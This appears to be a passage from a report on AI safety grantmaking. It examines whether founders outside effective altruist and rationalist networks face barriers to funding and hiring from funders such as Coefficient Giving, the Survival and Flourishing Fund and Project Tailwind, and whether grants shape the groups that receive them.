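Grantmakers have the same problem Altair had in choosing colleagues, but with more money at stake. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. He had just spent two and a half years doing this at Coefficient Giving, and he expected the field to give away more than $1 billion in 2026. That would be at least $17 million to $33 million per full-time grantmaker.

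These numbers are bad for small, unknown groups. A grantmaker distributing $30 million a year in grants of $50,000 would have to make 600 grants, more than two every working day. It is far quicker to give a few million dollars each to organisations whose work the grantmaker already follows. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Proposals from strangers presumably take longest to check, though Hazell doesn't claim that strangers suffered most from this.

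The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits people to recommend grants for each round. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes an open call for $20–40 million with 12 recommenders across three tracks, one of them for work that helps the disempowered. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, says that he spent well over the required hours as a recommender but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". Those heuristics could include a familiar name or a record of good work, but it is unclear how much he relied on either.

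Outsiders can apply for smaller sums more easily. Manifund lets individual donors make their own funding decisions, sometimes within days, and BlueDot began offering fast grants to new projects in 2026. People anywhere can apply through Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page in a few minutes. However, Lightcone warns that it is almost impossible to send money to India or Russia. Even a well-connected founder in Bengaluru would have that problem, so some of the difficulty outside the West isn't caused by a lack of connections.

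*We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a public database of projects seeking money, with a "trust and signal layer" to help donors judge them, and a first round of grants totaling $1 million, each between $5,000 and $50,000. This could help founders with no contacts in the field if the signals come from checking their work, but signals based mostly on endorsements by people already in the field would help founders who have friends there.

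AI companies sometimes offer computing time instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. EleutherAI started on donated computing time, but a nonprofit can't pay salaries with credits.

### Biderman and the big foundations

Conventional foundations can be just as hard to convince. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in February 2025 that when Stella Biderman asks major foundations to support EleutherAI, she is used to hearing, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI had raised about $137 million in donations in its first four years, then set up a company in 2019 so that it could take investors' money.

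The question is fair, and any nonprofit that trains AI models could face it, whatever its founders' ties to effective altruism. But it is about whether to trust the founder, and a foundation officer who had known Biderman for ten years would need less persuading. Biderman has already turned down $100 million to keep EleutherAI a nonprofit, which is about as much proof as a founder can offer.

Her experience also suggests that a founder can be unknown to more than one group of donors. Conventional foundations backed Timnit Gebru's DAIR, but Gebru was already famous from her dispute with Google. A founder unknown to both effective altruists and the Ford Foundation has to persuade strangers whichever of them they approach.

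### Hiring

Funders at the core of these networks often help their grantees find staff. Hazell says a grantmaker's ordinary tasks include introducing people to each other and suggesting candidates for important jobs, and he guesses that he spent a third of his time on work other than grants. METR hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, according to Transformer. An outside founder can advertise the same jobs, but has fewer people to ask whether an applicant is any good.

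MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so thousands of others may be looking for a way into AI safety. Some of them are probably very capable, and a founder without connections could do well by hiring them, but would have Altair's problem of working out which ones they are.

Pay is a problem for any nonprofit. Biderman told the Chronicle that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away EleutherAI's employees at three or four times their previous pay. Coefficient Giving now tells the founders it supports to budget for salaries high enough to attract the best people. An organisation without a large donor can't do that, and has to rely more on people who believe in its mission.

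### How funders look for founders

Coefficient Giving thinks the field has too few founders. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. If so, many outsiders may be missing from the field because they never apply.

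Coefficient's first response probably favoured people it could already find. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by the leader of a Coefficient team, explains that the team had closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time looking for missing projects and headhunting people to run them. Headhunting leaves out people the staff haven't heard of, who could have answered an open call. The post also names four grantmakers whom the team hired early in their careers. A commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, which suggests a fairly narrow circle, though the sample is tiny.

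Coefficient Giving reopened a route to funding when it launched Project Tailwind in September 2026. The *Project Tailwind* page invites anyone to propose an ambitious safety project, and promises talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for people who refer successful founders. Grants start at $200,000 for developing an idea and can exceed $200 million for a large organisation. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists useful backgrounds, such as building secure systems, auditing or running a company, and none of them requires previous involvement in the movement.

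Some features will still help insiders. Coefficient doesn't promise to answer every submission. It also strongly recommends that founders first talk to people already working on the problem, partly because doing so will give them "credible supporters". This is sensible advice, but an outsider must first find out who those people are. Depending on whom the scouts know, scouts and referral bounties may bring in founders from well outside the movement or just reward its members for recommending their friends.

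Tailwind also automatically rejects projects that don't directly address catastrophic risks. Encode would have failed this test in 2020.

Coefficient Giving hopes to find founders "especially among staff currently working at frontier AI companies". Many of these people have no tie to effective altruism, but some do. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruist conference in early 2026. *Open Thread 451*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, advertised Tailwind just below an update on meetups for effective altruist students. It is too early to know whom Tailwind will choose.

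The incubator Catalyze Impact tries to replace several of the missing connections by matching people with co-founders, giving them mentors and introducing them to donors. Its first programme, held in London in the winter of 2024–25, was open to founders from any country, and eleven organisations took part. At least three were companies, so the size of the intake overstates the number of nonprofits the programme produced.

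Participants in Catalyze's programme had varied backgrounds. Jai Dhyani, the founder of Luthien, had spent more than a decade as an engineer at large technology companies, while another founder had already built a dataset of writing on alignment. One hardware company had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The participants' biographies are too short to show how many came from outside effective altruist and rationalist networks. Catalyze ran the programme from the offices of a London safety group and presented the participants to donors on LessWrong, so newcomers who were admitted soon met central people in those networks.

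### Other reasons for the gap

Effective altruists may dominate AI safety mainly because they started early, when there were hardly any other founders to shut out. Coefficient Giving says that very few philanthropists were seriously considering the risks of AI when it began funding this work. Forbes India's *Change agents* traces Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's early interest in AI to effective altruism, although Tuna prefers to stress the ideas over the label. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montréal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

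An early start explains the 2010s well, but by 2025 safety was a popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. If an early start were the whole explanation, outsiders should be catching up. Four of the five outside-founded organisations in this report's count began in 2020 or later, but most of the core's organisations did too, so the count can't show whether outsiders are catching up.

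Because these networks started early, their members also got to know each other early, and people who met in those years now decide on many of the grants and jobs in AI safety. MATS got its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk. The students had no record of running such a programme, but their group focused on the same risks that worried the funder.

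Lack of public money is another explanation. Transformer says American federal agencies have a "limited appetite" for alignment research, so most organisations depend on donors who worry about advanced AI. It gives no figures, and the claim would better explain why outsiders need those donors than why they have trouble reaching them. Public money also doesn't remove the core's advantage, since several of the European Commission's contracts went to groups from the core.

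Coefficient Giving's willingness to fund outsiders is better evidence that they aren't shut out. In a 2025 call for technical research, it encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and offered to fund new organisations as well as individual projects. It has also supported LawZero and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, but their founders have won prizes, which reassure a funder about as much as a mutual friend's recommendation would.

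Coefficient Giving does want more donors, partly because of limits on its own giving. It says some conservative policy groups might do useful work but be a poor fit for Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants. New donors could support those groups. But many of the next donors may come from the same circles. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer expects effective altruism to have an outsized influence on where the company's new fortunes go.

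Measuring the barrier directly would require comparing how often funders accept equally good proposals from people with and without ties to the networks. No funder seems to have published the figures needed for this. Knowing people in the networks clearly makes the process faster, but for now it is only a reasonable guess that it also affects who gets funded.

### Does the money change an outside-founded group?

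A grant from the core could change an organisation even if nobody gives it orders. Hazell describes asking applicants to expand one part of a budget and shrink another, suggesting jobs they hadn't thought of, and making the second half of a grant depend on milestones. Grantmakers also propose new projects to organisations they already fund. A director can refuse, but will probably hesitate if the grant is due for renewal.

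To detect such changes, someone would have to compare a group's agenda, senior hires and public positions before and after the grant. They would also need similar groups that didn't get one, because ChatGPT changed many organisations' priorities at about the time the money was growing. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for any outside-founded organisation, so there are only scattered cases:

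- EleutherAI, which is of mixed origin, appointed a head of alignment research in early 2023, months before its grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant therefore can't have caused the appointment.
- PauseAI demanded a pause before it had money from the core and still demands one. But its largest grants came only in 2026, and donors may have chosen it because they liked its position.
- Encode's agenda changed most, but its early grants have no known dates.

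Even a careful comparison might not show changes that a group makes in the hope of getting a grant. If an applicant changed course after a refusal like the one EleutherAI got from the Long-Term Future Fund, the change would come before any money, so it would seem unrelated to the funding.

There is better evidence that grants change what individual researchers study. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a grantmaker writes that a colleague funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. The grantmaker counts this as a success, and it may well be one, but it means the funding determined what those researchers studied. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, quoted in Transformer, blames Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers" for what he considers misguided enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability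 research. None of this shows an organisation giving up a position to please a donor.

Tsimerman's institute is a good case for examining a funder's influence, because its first known money came from Coefficient Giving. He works in Toronto, but the institute is trying to bring 10 to 30 mathematicians to the Bay Area by January 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten. Whether or not Coefficient had any say in the location, many of the people the mathematicians meet there will belong to the core of the effective altruist and rationalist networks.
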